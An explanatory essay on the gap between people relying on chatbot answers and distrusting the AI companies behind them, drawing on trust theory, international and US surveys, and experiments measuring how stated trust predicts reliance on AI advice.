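# Why users rely on chatbot outputs while distrusting the firms that build them

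## Reliance, trust in the output and trust in the company

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which generate text from statistical patterns in vast amounts of writing. People ask chatbots about symptoms, contracts, homework and money, and often do what the answer recommends. Some of the same people say they don't trust the companies that build them. This seems inconsistent, since the company trains the chatbot, runs it and can change it overnight. Management researchers and philosophers have studied similar puzzles about trust for decades, and their distinctions help to show how far relying on a chatbot really conflicts with distrusting its maker.

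Suppose a self-employed translator filling in a tax form asks a chatbot whether she can deduct part of her rent for the room she works in. The chatbot answers yes and explains how to calculate the share. She enters the figure and submits the form. That evening she reads the company's promise not to train later models on her conversations, and she does not believe it.

The translator relied on the chatbot. Reliance means acting on a chatbot's output, whatever the user says about trusting it. She also had trust in the output, which is the belief that what the chatbot says is accurate or serves the user. She did not have trust in the company, which is the belief that the firm that builds the chatbot is competent, honest and well-intentioned. She distrusted the firm, since distrust is an expectation of harm or bad faith and she expected the firm to break its word. She therefore shows the gap,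 which is reliance on a chatbot, or trust in its output, combined with distrust of the company that built it.

A person can easily have one of these without the others. If the form had been due at midnight, she might have used the figure while thinking it was probably wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites the philosopher Richard Holton, who argues that relying on something only means planning on the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do while having doubts. She might also have believed the answer and paid an accountant anyway, which would be trust in the output without reliance.

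A user's evidence about the answer also differs from her evidence about the firm. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) discusses the errors that arise from the way language models generate text separately from the conduct of the producers, who, it says, name broad categories of training data but withhold the specifics. Getting better at spotting invented citations, for example, would not help the user find out what happens to her chat logs.

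### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In a widely cited paper on trust in workplaces, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. A person takes a risk only when she acts on that willingness, and they call this action "risk taking in relationship". In their model, she acts if her trust in the other party is greater than the risk she sees in the situation. That risk covers whatever is at stake apart from her opinion of the other party. So the translator might follow the chatbot on a small deduction and ignore it on the sale of a house, without changing her opinion of it. A good outcome then improves her view of the other party for next time, and a bad one worsens it.

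Some people are generally more trusting than others. Beyond that, Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three judgements about the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so it does not automatically carry over from tax law to medicine. Benevolence is how much the other party wants to do the truster good, aside from a profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A party that consistently pursues profit at all costs therefore lacks integrity in this sense, unless the truster accepts that principle.

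The three can vary independently. In one of their examples, an employee hesitates to confess a mistake to a prospective mentor of excellent ability and known integrity, because a mentor with no attachment to her might use the information to benefit the firm at her expense. Similarly, the translator may think an AI company's engineers are highly able and still prefer that they never see her accounts.

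Zheng, Wang and Pinto (2023) found in *When Does Competence Matter?* that competence raised trust only when the trustee's character was high. If that holds for chatbots, the translator's case is harder to explain, because she thinks poorly of the company's character but still believes the chatbot's answer. Either she judges the chatbot's character separately from the company's, or her attitude to the chatbot falls short of full trust.

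Mayer and colleagues limit trust to an identifiable party that the truster sees as acting with a will of its own. They point out that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather, and that his opinion of the forecasters' accuracy affects only how large he thinks the risk is. A user who sees a chatbot as an elaborate calculator would be in the same position. She has a view about its accuracy, but the company is the only party she could trust or distrust in this strict sense. Trust in the output, defined as a belief, is a looser concept that includes her view.

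Other researchers apply the whole vocabulary of trust to the machine. In *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?*, Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025) sorted Reddit posts by the kind of trust or distrust they expressed. One of their categories, benevolence, is the belief that generative AI acts with good intentions. They treated opinions of the responsible companies as one of six possible reasons for trusting or distrusting the technology, so a post by the translator would get a label for her view of the AI but no separate label for her view of the firm.

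### Trusting and merely relying

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier describes a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food on the shelves. The customers may have nowhere else to go, so they keep buying there, with suspicion and anxiety. "We can still rely where we no longer trust," Baier writes. They may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, which is different from counting on their neighbours to mean them no harm.

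For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on her good will towards oneself, whereas mere reliance can rest on the other person's habits, fears or interests, which are all compatible with indifference or even ill will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. People who trust, by contrast, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* argues that most later philosophers have wrongly kept only betrayal from this phrase and forgotten "let down". The milder term probably suits chatbots better, because few people would call a wrong answer about rent a betrayal, though some might feel let down.

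Baier also notices that the two kinds of dependence mix. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper to guard against poisoners because he cares about his profits, and also trust him to want his customers unharmed, at least while that costs him nothing. The translator could likewise reason that a company whose chatbot gives bad tax advice will lose customers, so the advice is probably sound. This reasoning doesn't assume any good will, but it also doesn't reassure her about her chat logs, which the company may profit from using. Mayer and colleagues similarly say that people can cooperate without trust if the other side's motives clearly match their own.

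Some philosophers don't accept good will as the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists objections, including that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Russell Hardin instead bases trust on self-interest. In his account, a trustworthy person takes the other's interests into her own because she wants the relationship to continue. On that view, the translator's reasoning about customers might count as trust. The encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he likes having them around to daydream about. He is reliable, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. A firm that gave good answers only to keep people typing would raise the same doubt. Choosing between Baier and Hardin changes what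 to call the translator's attitude more than it changes the explanation of her behaviour, which is that she counts on the company's interests where they match hers.

### Distrust and low trust

A person who does not trust a company may simply have no opinion of it. In *Trust and Distrust* (2020), D'Cruz says he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues with financial planning, because he has no basis for either. Distrust requires more than a lack of trust. D'Cruz cites the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who holds that distrusting someone to do something means believing she has a commitment to do it but not relying on her to meet it. The translator's attitude to the data promise fits this account well, because the company has made a commitment in writing and she makes no plans that depend on it.

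Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, built a framework for relationships in which trust and distrust coexist. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, set out the framework's definitions of trust as a confident positive expectation about another's conduct and distrust as a confident negative one. Confidence separates distrust from low trust. A person with low trust is unsure and hesitates, while a person with high distrust is fairly sure that something bad will happen and is fearful, sceptical and watchful.

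If that is right, trust and distrust need separate scales, and a relationship can be high or low on each. Two people who have just met are usually low on both. High trust with low distrust develops from many good experiences and few bad ones. When distrust is high and trust is low, people avoid each other or, if they cannot, monitor and limit their dealings. The 2006 review's example of high trust with high distrust is Italian political journalists, who cultivate politicians as sources and then check their claims before printing them.

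An older view places trust and distrust at the high and low ends of a single scale. Chen (2025), in *Advancing Theoretical Integration of Distrust*, counts Mayer and colleagues among those who hold it. When Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie reviewed the evidence for two separate scales, it was thin. A few early studies had found that measures of distrust separated from measures of trust, but they thought an enormous amount of measurement work remained. Pessianzadeh and colleagues, who apply the distinction to generative AI, also cite brain research in which trust and distrust involved different processes. Even someone who prefers a single scale has to distinguish its middle from its low end, because a user with no view of OpenAI and a user who expects OpenAI to deceive her would both say no if asked whether they trust it.

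### Four types of person

Putting behaviour and the two attitudes together gives four types of person who matter for the gap.

| Type | Uses the chatbot | Trusts the output | Attitude to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full truster | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Output-only truster | Yes | Yes | Distrust |
| Reluctant user | Yes | No | Distrust |
| Abstainer | No | No | Distrust |

Someone may also think a company is honest but its product is not yet good enough. And because a chatbot's ability varies by domain, a person who distrusts the company can trust the chatbot's answers about grammar but not use it for questions about her health.

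The translator trusts only the output. A reluctant user might be a man whose bank has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot. He thinks the chatbot is often wrong and the company that built it wants his data, but he uses it because he needs his card unblocked today. He is in the same position as the customer in Baier's shop. Mayer and colleagues likewise list a lack of alternatives among the reasons people may cooperate without trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that people forced to rely on someone they distrust still try to keep a safe distance. He may do so by giving the chatbot as little information as it will accept and checking his account afterwards.

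The translator and the bank customer both rely on a chatbot while distrusting the company. They might look the same in a log of their conversations, and asking whether they trust the company would not distinguish them either, but their reliance needs different explanations. For the translator, the question is why her low opinion of the company has not spread to the chatbot's answers. The bank customer distrusts the answers too, either because his opinion of the company spread to them or because he formed the two opinions separately, so the question is why he still uses the chatbot. The reason is probably his circumstances, such as what else is available, how much it costs and who requires him to use the chatbot. He would leave it at once if the bank reopened its telephone line, whereas the translator might not bother to see an accountant even if offered a free hour. A run of bad answers could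 make her stop using the chatbot, but would only confirm what he already thought.

Surveys can measure how many people belong to each type, but testing whether the wary ones are any better at catching wrong answers requires experiments.

### Why the attitudes need not conflict

Philosophers mostly agree that nobody can trust and distrust the same person about the same matter at the same time. Lewicki and his co-authors describe people doing both, but the example in the 2006 review involves different matters, since someone trusts a spouse with the children but not with the premium sports car. Baier similarly treats trust as a relation with three places, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. Mayer and colleagues say that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?"

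The translator's attitudes are consistent once we specify whom she trusts or distrusts, and with what. She trusts the chatbot with a point of tax law and distrusts the company with her private conversations, so both the party and the matter differ. Even if she regarded the chatbot as merely the company speaking, she could still believe without contradiction that the company knows the tax rules and will misuse her data, because these are separate matters.

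D'Cruz's account of distrust shows a limit to this defence. Distrust tends to spread from one domain to others more readily than trust does. Doubts about an electrician's wiring need not extend to his plumbing, though they start to if he seems unaware of what he is bad at. Doubts about someone's goodwill spread much further, because a person indifferent to my interests in one matter is likely to be indifferent to them in others. Still, D'Cruz allows that one can reasonably rely on a man for certain tasks in his work while thinking very badly of his character.

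A question about deducting rent looks like such a task, since the company has no obvious reason to want the translator to get it wrong. But if she asks which accounting software to buy, and the company takes a commission from one of the sellers, the motives she distrusts could directly affect the answer. She could still accept the recommendation, perhaps because she doesn't know about the commission or has seen the same product praised elsewhere, but she could no longer say that her distrust of the company was unrelated to the answer.

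## What surveys find about trust in chatbots and in AI companies

The most quoted figures on the gap come from the Global Dialogues, a survey that the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project runs every two months. In 2025, more than 6,000 people across 70 countries took part over seven rounds. *How the World Lives with AI*, the project's summary of that year, reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots and about 34% trust AI companies.

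The two percentages come from differently worded questions. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, respondents rated how far they trusted chatbots to "act in their best interests" and AI companies to "do what is right". A company can serve its customers well and still wrong other people, for instance by training its models on novels without paying the novelists. Someone who believes this would give a high answer to the first question and a low answer to the second, even if both questions were about the company. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the first question is mostly about benevolence and the second mostly about integrity, so some of the 21-point difference may come from the wording. The project asked about 1,000 people both questions in each of three rounds and found the same split each time. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the split,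 but the wording could still have affected the results in every round.

The choice of respondents affects the results too. *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025) describes how Prolific, which supplies participants for online research, recruits them. Prolific matches each world region's share of the sample to its share of the world's population. Where it has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country, but where members are scarce, anyone from the region can join until the places are filled. The participants then spend half an hour in an online discussion about AI. People who sign up for this are probably more at ease with software than others in their region. About half of the participants in the early rounds used AI daily by choice, which is a lot for a sample meant to represent the whole world. Heavy users tend to trust AI's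 answers more, so the 55% is probably too high for the world's population. The 34% may also be too high, so it is hard to tell how the sampling affects the difference between the two figures.

### The 58% figure

The same summary reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Read literally, this means the project compared each person's two answers and found the chatbot ahead for 58% of them. Other accounts give 58% as the share who trust chatbots, with a separate figure for elected officials. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, which describes the fourth round and its 1,052 participants, reports that 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. *Who do you trust more* (2025), from the newsletter Project Liberty, gives the same figures, and Banks gives 58%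 and 30%. Another edition of Project Liberty gives 58% for chatbots and 35% for AI companies, which matches the 23-point difference that Tech and Social Cohesion mentions.

This suggests that 58% is the share of respondents who trusted chatbots in one round, and that the words "more than" were mistakenly added later. A majority might also have rated chatbots above politicians, but it would be a coincidence if that share were also 58%. When the project asked directly whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives, only 37% agreed. The project has published its dataset, so anyone can calculate the share who rated chatbots higher than politicians.

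The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* puts trust in chatbots at 50%, combining the fourth survey round with two others of similar size. If 58% of respondents trusted chatbots in the fourth round, the other two rounds must have averaged about 46%. Chance alone would rarely produce a 12-point difference between samples of a thousand, so the project may have counted the answers in different ways. "About half" is therefore a better summary of its published figures than any exact percentage.

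### What Americans think of AI companies

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. In it, 49% said they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The 2024 question asked whether people had ever used one, which would include those who tried ChatGPT once and stopped, so current use probably grew by more than 16 points.

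The Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) also reports how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Some 59% had little or no confidence (38% "not too much" and 21% none), while 25% had some, 8% had quite a bit or a great deal, and 6% were not sure. The share with little or no confidence was also 59% in August 2024, so opinion of the companies barely changed while chatbots gained many users. However, the question covers any US company that uses AI, so some respondents may have been thinking of other businesses, such as their health insurers, rather than the firms that build chatbots.

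*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (ABC News, 2026) reports that 69% of Americans answered "a little" or "not at all" when a survey by CNN and KFF, a health policy research organisation, asked how far they trust AI developers to do what is best for users. The survey interviewed 2,480 US adults online and by telephone between 7 and 31 May 2026, with a margin of error of 3 points (KFF, 2026). The question resembles the Global Dialogues one about chatbots, which also asks whether users' interests are looked after. However, the difference between CNN's 69% and Global Dialogues' 55% can't be treated as a gap in trust, because the first figure describes Americans and the second describes a worldwide online panel.

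Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Gallup asked about businesses in general, most of which buy AI from other companies.

These polls show low trust more clearly than distrust. A person who says she trusts a company "a little" might distrust it and be answering politely, or she might actually trust it a little. When pollsters combine the bottom two answers, they obscure D'Cruz's distinction between distrust and having no basis for a view, especially if they don't offer "don't know" as an answer.

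### ChatGPT and OpenAI under the same wording

The polling company Morning Consult asks about ChatGPT and OpenAI in the same words, which avoids the problem with the Global Dialogues questions. Its daily surveys cover thousands of brands and ask people whether they trust each one to do the right thing. The possible answers are "a lot", "some", "not much", "not at all" and no opinion. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) puts ChatGPT's net trust, the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it, at +18.0 in the United States. For OpenAI, in March and April 2026, 13% answered "a lot", 19% "some", 11% "not much" and 12% "not at all", which gives a net trust of +9 (32% minus 23%).

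So ChatGPT has higher net trust than OpenAI even when the wording is the same, but the difference is only nine points, and more Americans trust OpenAI than distrust it. The remaining 44% have no opinion of OpenAI, which pulls its net trust towards zero. Laughlin doesn't give the no-opinion share for ChatGPT, but it is probably much lower. If 80% of people had an opinion of ChatGPT and split between trust and distrust in the same proportions as for OpenAI, ChatGPT's net trust would be +13, almost halfway from OpenAI's +9 to ChatGPT's actual +18. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a survey in several countries, also found trust concentrated in the major brands, with ChatGPT first.

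Companies with very different reputations can also have the same net trust score. Anthropic and Meta AI both score +8 in Laughlin's figures, but 30% of Americans distrust Meta AI, while only 9% distrust Anthropic because 73% have no opinion of it.

A product category can also have a positive score and still be distrusted more than most others. When Morning Consult counts distrust only among people who know a brand, AI is the tenth most distrusted of 198 product categories, between hard seltzers and social media.

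Morning Consult got a much worse result when it asked about AI companies as a group. In a separate survey of 1,048 US adults on 6 May 2026, the share who thought AI companies could be trusted to use AI responsibly was 14 points smaller than the share who thought they could not (a net score of −14). Unlike the question about OpenAI, this one concerned a whole industry and its responsible use of AI, and either difference could have lowered the score. AI companies still did better than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). Only respondents themselves, their families and their friends had positive scores, so at least part of the poor opinion of AI companies is a poor opinion of institutions generally.

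| Source | Whom people judged, and on what | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US companies, on developing and using AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence |
| CNN poll, in ABC News | Companies developing AI tools, on doing what is best for users | 69% trust them a little or not at all |
| Gallup | Businesses, on using AI responsibly | 27% trust them a lot or some |
| Laughlin | AI companies, on using AI responsibly | Net trust of −14 |
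| Laughlin | OpenAI, on doing the right thing | 32% trust, 23% distrust, 44% no opinion |

Respondents to the May survey also chose which statements about AI companies they agreed with. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 24% agreed that the companies' products help people do their jobs more effectively. This fits the idea that people rate the companies' ability above their integrity. But only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither statement about the leaders. This again looks more like uncertainty than settled distrust.

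Chatbot use and trust in AI brands rose together for most of 2025. Laughlin describes trust as falling while use rises, but that has been the pattern only since October 2025. The share of Americans who say they use chatbots went from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average net trust across ten AI brands rose from about 6 at the start of 2025 to about 12 in October, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026, which is still higher than when the series began. The fall coincided with news of layoffs that employers attributed to AI and of mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, though Laughlin doesn't test whether the news caused it. Opinion of AI in general worsened faster. The share of Americans who do not trust it at all went from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. In the year to April 2026, ChatGPT lost 1.4 points of net trust and OpenAI lost 2.2, so trust in the product fell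 only slightly less than trust in its maker.

### When trust in the output is low too

Several American surveys find that people distrust what AI produces almost as much as they distrust the companies that build it. In mid-February, YouGov (2026) found that 58% of Americans do not trust AI much or at all. The following week, Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in the companies. Even so, 63% of YouGov's respondents had used AI, and 23% used it regularly.

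People express even less trust when asked how often they can trust AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March how much of the time people "can trust the information generated by AI". Only 3% said almost all of the time and 18% said most of the time, while 49% said only some of the time and 27% said hardly ever. The answers had been nearly the same in April 2025. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 US adults in November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" (*AI Adoption Report*, 2026). Half expressed at least some trust, with 5% answering "a lot" and 45% "some".

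These results conflict less than they seem to. A user who finds a chatbot right about recipes but wrong about train times could tell NORC she has some trust in it and tell Quinnipiac she can trust it only some of the time. Whether she is recorded as trusting it depends on which answers the pollster counts as trust. If "some of the time" counted, Quinnipiac's total would be 70%.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in Britain in December 2025 and found much more trust. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, but only 38% did so for advice on personal relationships. The questions may have raised these figures, because the researchers first described what an AI chatbot is and then asked about one topic at a time. Americans who hear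 only "AI" may think of something other than chatbots. When Pew asked people for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction.

The sample probably raised reported trust as well. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, which also supplies participants for the Global Dialogues. Their respondents matched the British population on age, gender and region, but 59% had a degree and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. In NORC's American data, 61% of people with a bachelor's degree trusted information from AI, compared with 41% of those who had not gone beyond high school. A sample with so many graduates should therefore report more trust even if the question wording makes no difference. Two of the surveys in which at least half the public trusts chatbots used Prolific, which complicates the usual account of the gap.

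### Differences between countries

Net trust in ChatGPT varies widely across the 28 countries Morning Consult tracks. It is +80.4 in Nigeria, +72.5 in India and +55.5 in Brazil, but only +11.2 in the United Kingdom, +6.7 in Australia and +3.0 in Canada. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia average 9.7, roughly 30 points below the other countries. Laughlin concludes that distrust is almost entirely confined to the English-speaking developed world. This is slightly overstated, since the Netherlands (+10.0) and Sweden (+10.5) score lower than the United Kingdom. The trend over the year to April 2026 supports him better, as ChatGPT's net trust fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia, and rose by about 10 points in India and 11 in Indonesia.

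The largest academic survey, which covers 47 countries, shows a similar divide. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), written for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. People in emerging economies are also more confident that industry will develop AI in the public interest. Since both kinds of trust are higher there, the gap between them need not be any wider. Morning Consult's country figures don't show whether it is, because they cover ChatGPT and Gemini but not the companies.

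Across all 47 countries, 66% of people use AI regularly and 46% are willing to trust it, for example by relying on its output or sharing information with it. In every country, people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety, security or impact on people and society. This resembles the split between trust in chatbots and trust in the companies that build them, but no company is mentioned. People could think an AI system works well and still worry about its effect on society, and they may express that worry when asked about AI companies. Some of what pollsters record as distrust of companies could therefore be unease about AI itself.

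Other questions produce a much smaller gap. In 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces the results. Of those surveyed, 55% trusted AI not to discriminate against any group of people, and 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The seven-point gap is a third of the one in the Global Dialogues. Neither Ipsos question is specifically about chatbots or their makers, but both surveys are multinational and took place in the same year, so the wording probably explains much of the disparity.

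Comparisons between countries need care. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people online, and the AI Index warns that their Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) reviewed 44 papers containing public surveys on AI and found that many reported their methods inconsistently and built Western assumptions about ethics into their questions. A question about whether a company does "what is right" seems especially likely to carry such assumptions.

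### How many people hold both views

To measure the gap itself, one has to know how many people trust the chatbot and distrust the company at the same time. Overall percentages only set limits on that number. Let A stand for trusting the chatbot and B for trusting the company. The people who hold A without B are all those who hold A, minus those who hold both. Since the people who hold both can't outnumber those who hold B, the share with A but not B must be at least P(A) − P(B). It also can't exceed the share who hold A, or the share who lack B. Therefore

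P(A) − P(B) ≤ P(A and not B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and 1 − P(B).

In the Global Dialogues, 55% of people trust chatbots and 34% trust AI companies. The share who trust chatbots but not the companies is therefore between 21%, if everyone who trusts the companies also trusts chatbots, and 55%, if no one trusts both. If the two attitudes were unrelated, it would be about 36% (55% of the 66% who don't trust the companies). The real figure is probably lower, because some people are more trusting in general and would tend to say yes to both questions.

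Even the lower limit of 21% doesn't show that anyone trusts a chatbot while distrusting its maker, because the people who don't trust AI companies include those who are neutral. If 45% of respondents distrust the companies and 21% are neutral, all the distrusters could be among the 45% who don't trust chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project writes that "the same people who trust AI systems deeply distrust AI companies". That may well be true of many of them, but the separate percentages don't prove it. They also don't prove the claim in Project Liberty's *Five AI paradoxes* (2026) that most people trust their chatbots more than the companies that built them.

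In Pew's survey, 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% have little or no confidence in AI companies. These figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults must be in both groups, and at most 49% can be. This means that anywhere from about a sixth of chatbot users to all of them could lack confidence in the companies.

CNN and KFF's joint survey gives a firmer minimum. KFF found that 59% of adults use AI tools or chatbots at least occasionally to find health information and advice. If CNN put its question about AI developers to the whole sample, 69% of the same people trust those companies little or not at all, so at least 28% of adults do both. That is nearly half of those who use AI for health information. This is the strongest evidence in any of these polls that a large group of Americans consults AI on something important while thinking poorly of the firms behind it. The evidence has two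 weaknesses. Respondents seem to have counted more than chatbots when KFF asked about "AI tools or chatbots", since only 20% of Pew's respondents get medical advice from chatbots. Some may have included the AI summaries at the top of search results, which 60% of Pew's respondents read. The 69% also includes people who trust AI companies "a little", which is not the same as distrusting them.

A stricter measure of distrust lowers the maximum share of Americans who could both use chatbots and distrust AI companies. Only 23% of Americans told Morning Consult that they distrust OpenAI, so at most 23% can be chatbot users who distrust it.

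Crosstabs, which break down the answers to one question by the answers to another, could replace these ranges with actual numbers. None of these surveys has a published crosstab of trust in the chatbot against trust in its maker, although the Global Dialogues dataset should make one possible. NORC has published one for use and trust in the output. Among people who use AI daily in their personal lives, 80% have some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never use it. Weighted by group size, these figures imply that about 43% of American adults use AI in their personal lives and trust its information at least somewhat, while about 21% use it with little or no trust. About a third of personal users therefore have little or no trust in the answers, but NORC did not ask what they think of the companies.

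Frequent users may think better of AI companies than other people do. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whether people would trust an AI company's chief executive or their member of Congress more on AI regulation. Adults overall preferred their member of Congress by 34% to 26%, with 40% unsure, but daily users preferred the chief executive by 44% to 34%. This might reflect a low opinion of Congress more than a high opinion of chief executives. Non-users surveyed by Pew also often cited worries about accuracy and privacy as reasons for staying away, which suggests that doubters are more common among non-users than users.

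Users still have some of these worries. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) grouped 1,320 US adults, surveyed in June and July 2026, by how much they had used AI in the past month. Only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. But 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected it to harm personal privacy and data security.

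If chatbot users in Pew's survey doubted the companies as often as everyone else, about 29% of American adults would both use chatbots and doubt the companies. Frequent users are more optimistic but worry about privacy just as much, which suggests that the real figure is somewhat lower, though not by much. Until someone publishes the overlap, a reasonable guess is a percentage in the twenties, or around half of all chatbot users.

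## How well stated trust predicts what users do

Chatbot users who doubt the companies, perhaps around half of all users, might follow a chatbot's answers less often than other users do. Surveys can't settle this, because they record only what people say they do. Experimenters can ask people how far they trust an AI system and then watch what they do with its advice. Most of these experiments measure trust in the system or its answers rather than in the company, and experiments that vary the company's name test something different. But distrust of the answers should reduce reliance more directly than distrust of the company does, so if distrust of the answers has only a small effect, distrust of the company probably does too.

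### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists often measure reliance with a design called the judge-advisor system. The participant, or judge, answers a question on her own, gets advice from a person or a program, and then gives a final answer. The change between her two answers shows how far she followed the advice.

When the answers are numbers, researchers express this change as the weight of advice:

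weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant has to estimate what percentage of households in a town own a bicycle. She first says 40, a chatbot says 60, and she ends up at 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 points toward the chatbot's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.75. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the chatbot and 1 if she had adopted its number.

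The measure works badly when the advice is close to the first estimate. If she had started at 58 and finished at 61, the weight would be 1.5, although she hardly changed her mind. If she had started at 60, the weight would be undefined, even if the chatbot's agreement made her much more confident.

When a question has two possible answers, researchers instead count how often participants whose first answer differs from the advice switch to it. Some participants would have switched without the advice, since a person who guessed the first time may guess differently the second time.

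### Where trust and reliance go together

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) found a very strong link between people's stated trust in an AI and their reliance on its answers. Sixty people with university degrees answered school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems in a row, and after each one learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers compared these ratings with whether the participant switched to the AI's answer on the next problem where their first answer differed from it. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the group.

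These figures make individual decisions look more predictable than they are, because they come from averages. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions at each trust level and correlated the level with the share of switches. If people switch 30% of the time when their trust is 3 and 60% when it is 8, the correlation between trust level and switching rate is 1.0. Across single decisions, with equal numbers at each level, it is only about 0.3, because many distrustful people still switch and many trusting people don't.

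Doctors also relied on the AI less when their trust was low, but they still relied on it. When the AI's diagnosis was correct and differed from a doctor's first one, the doctor switched to it 32% of the time if their trust was low and 60% of the time otherwise.

The design also favoured finding that trust predicts behaviour, because participants rated the same AI on the same kind of problem moments before their next decision, whereas pollsters ask about AI in general. The AI was a simulation that displayed an answer and a confidence score, so the result might not apply to conversations with a chatbot.

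Trust is also closely related to what people say they intend to do. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, trust was the strongest correlate of how much people intended to rely on the advice. However, participants reported both in the same evaluation, so someone with a good impression of the advice could easily have rated both highly. The study doesn't show whether anyone would have invested money based on the advice.

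### Where they come apart

According to *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Klingbeil and colleagues found in 2024 that people followed AI advice even when it contradicted clear evidence and had bad consequences for themselves and others. More recent experiments have compared what people do with how they rate the AI.

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 US adults to plan four events, including a camping trip and an office recruitment event. Before each, participants rated their confidence in AI for planning it. They could then request advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand, and did so for 81% of the events. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence multiplied the odds of asking by about five. Confidence mattered much less once people had the advice, as the same rise increased the similarity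 between the advice and the finished plan by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. More than half of the plans made with advice were over 80% similar to it, so many people kept most of the advice whatever they had thought of AI beforehand.

Participants also answered broader questions at the end, such as how comfortable they felt relying on generative AI for important tasks. Their answers did not reliably predict how closely they followed the advice. But similar wording is an imperfect sign of reliance, because a participant whose text resembles the advice may have read it and agreed with it, or may have pasted it in to finish sooner.

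In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used conversations instead of fixed text. Students answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. Depending on the group, it was right about all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. Afterwards, the students rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to follow the model's advice in a real situation.

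In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the second, 128 students did not.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Rating, answers shown | Followed on the fifth | Rating, answers not shown | Followed on the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 4.1 | 95% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Half right | 3.9 | 80% | 3.9 | 88% |
| All wrong | 2.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 89% |

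When students saw the answers, their trust ratings and their reliance on the model fell together, as expected if trust guides behaviour. But students who had watched the model fail four times in a row rated it only 2.5 out of 7, and 61% of them still followed its answer on the last question.

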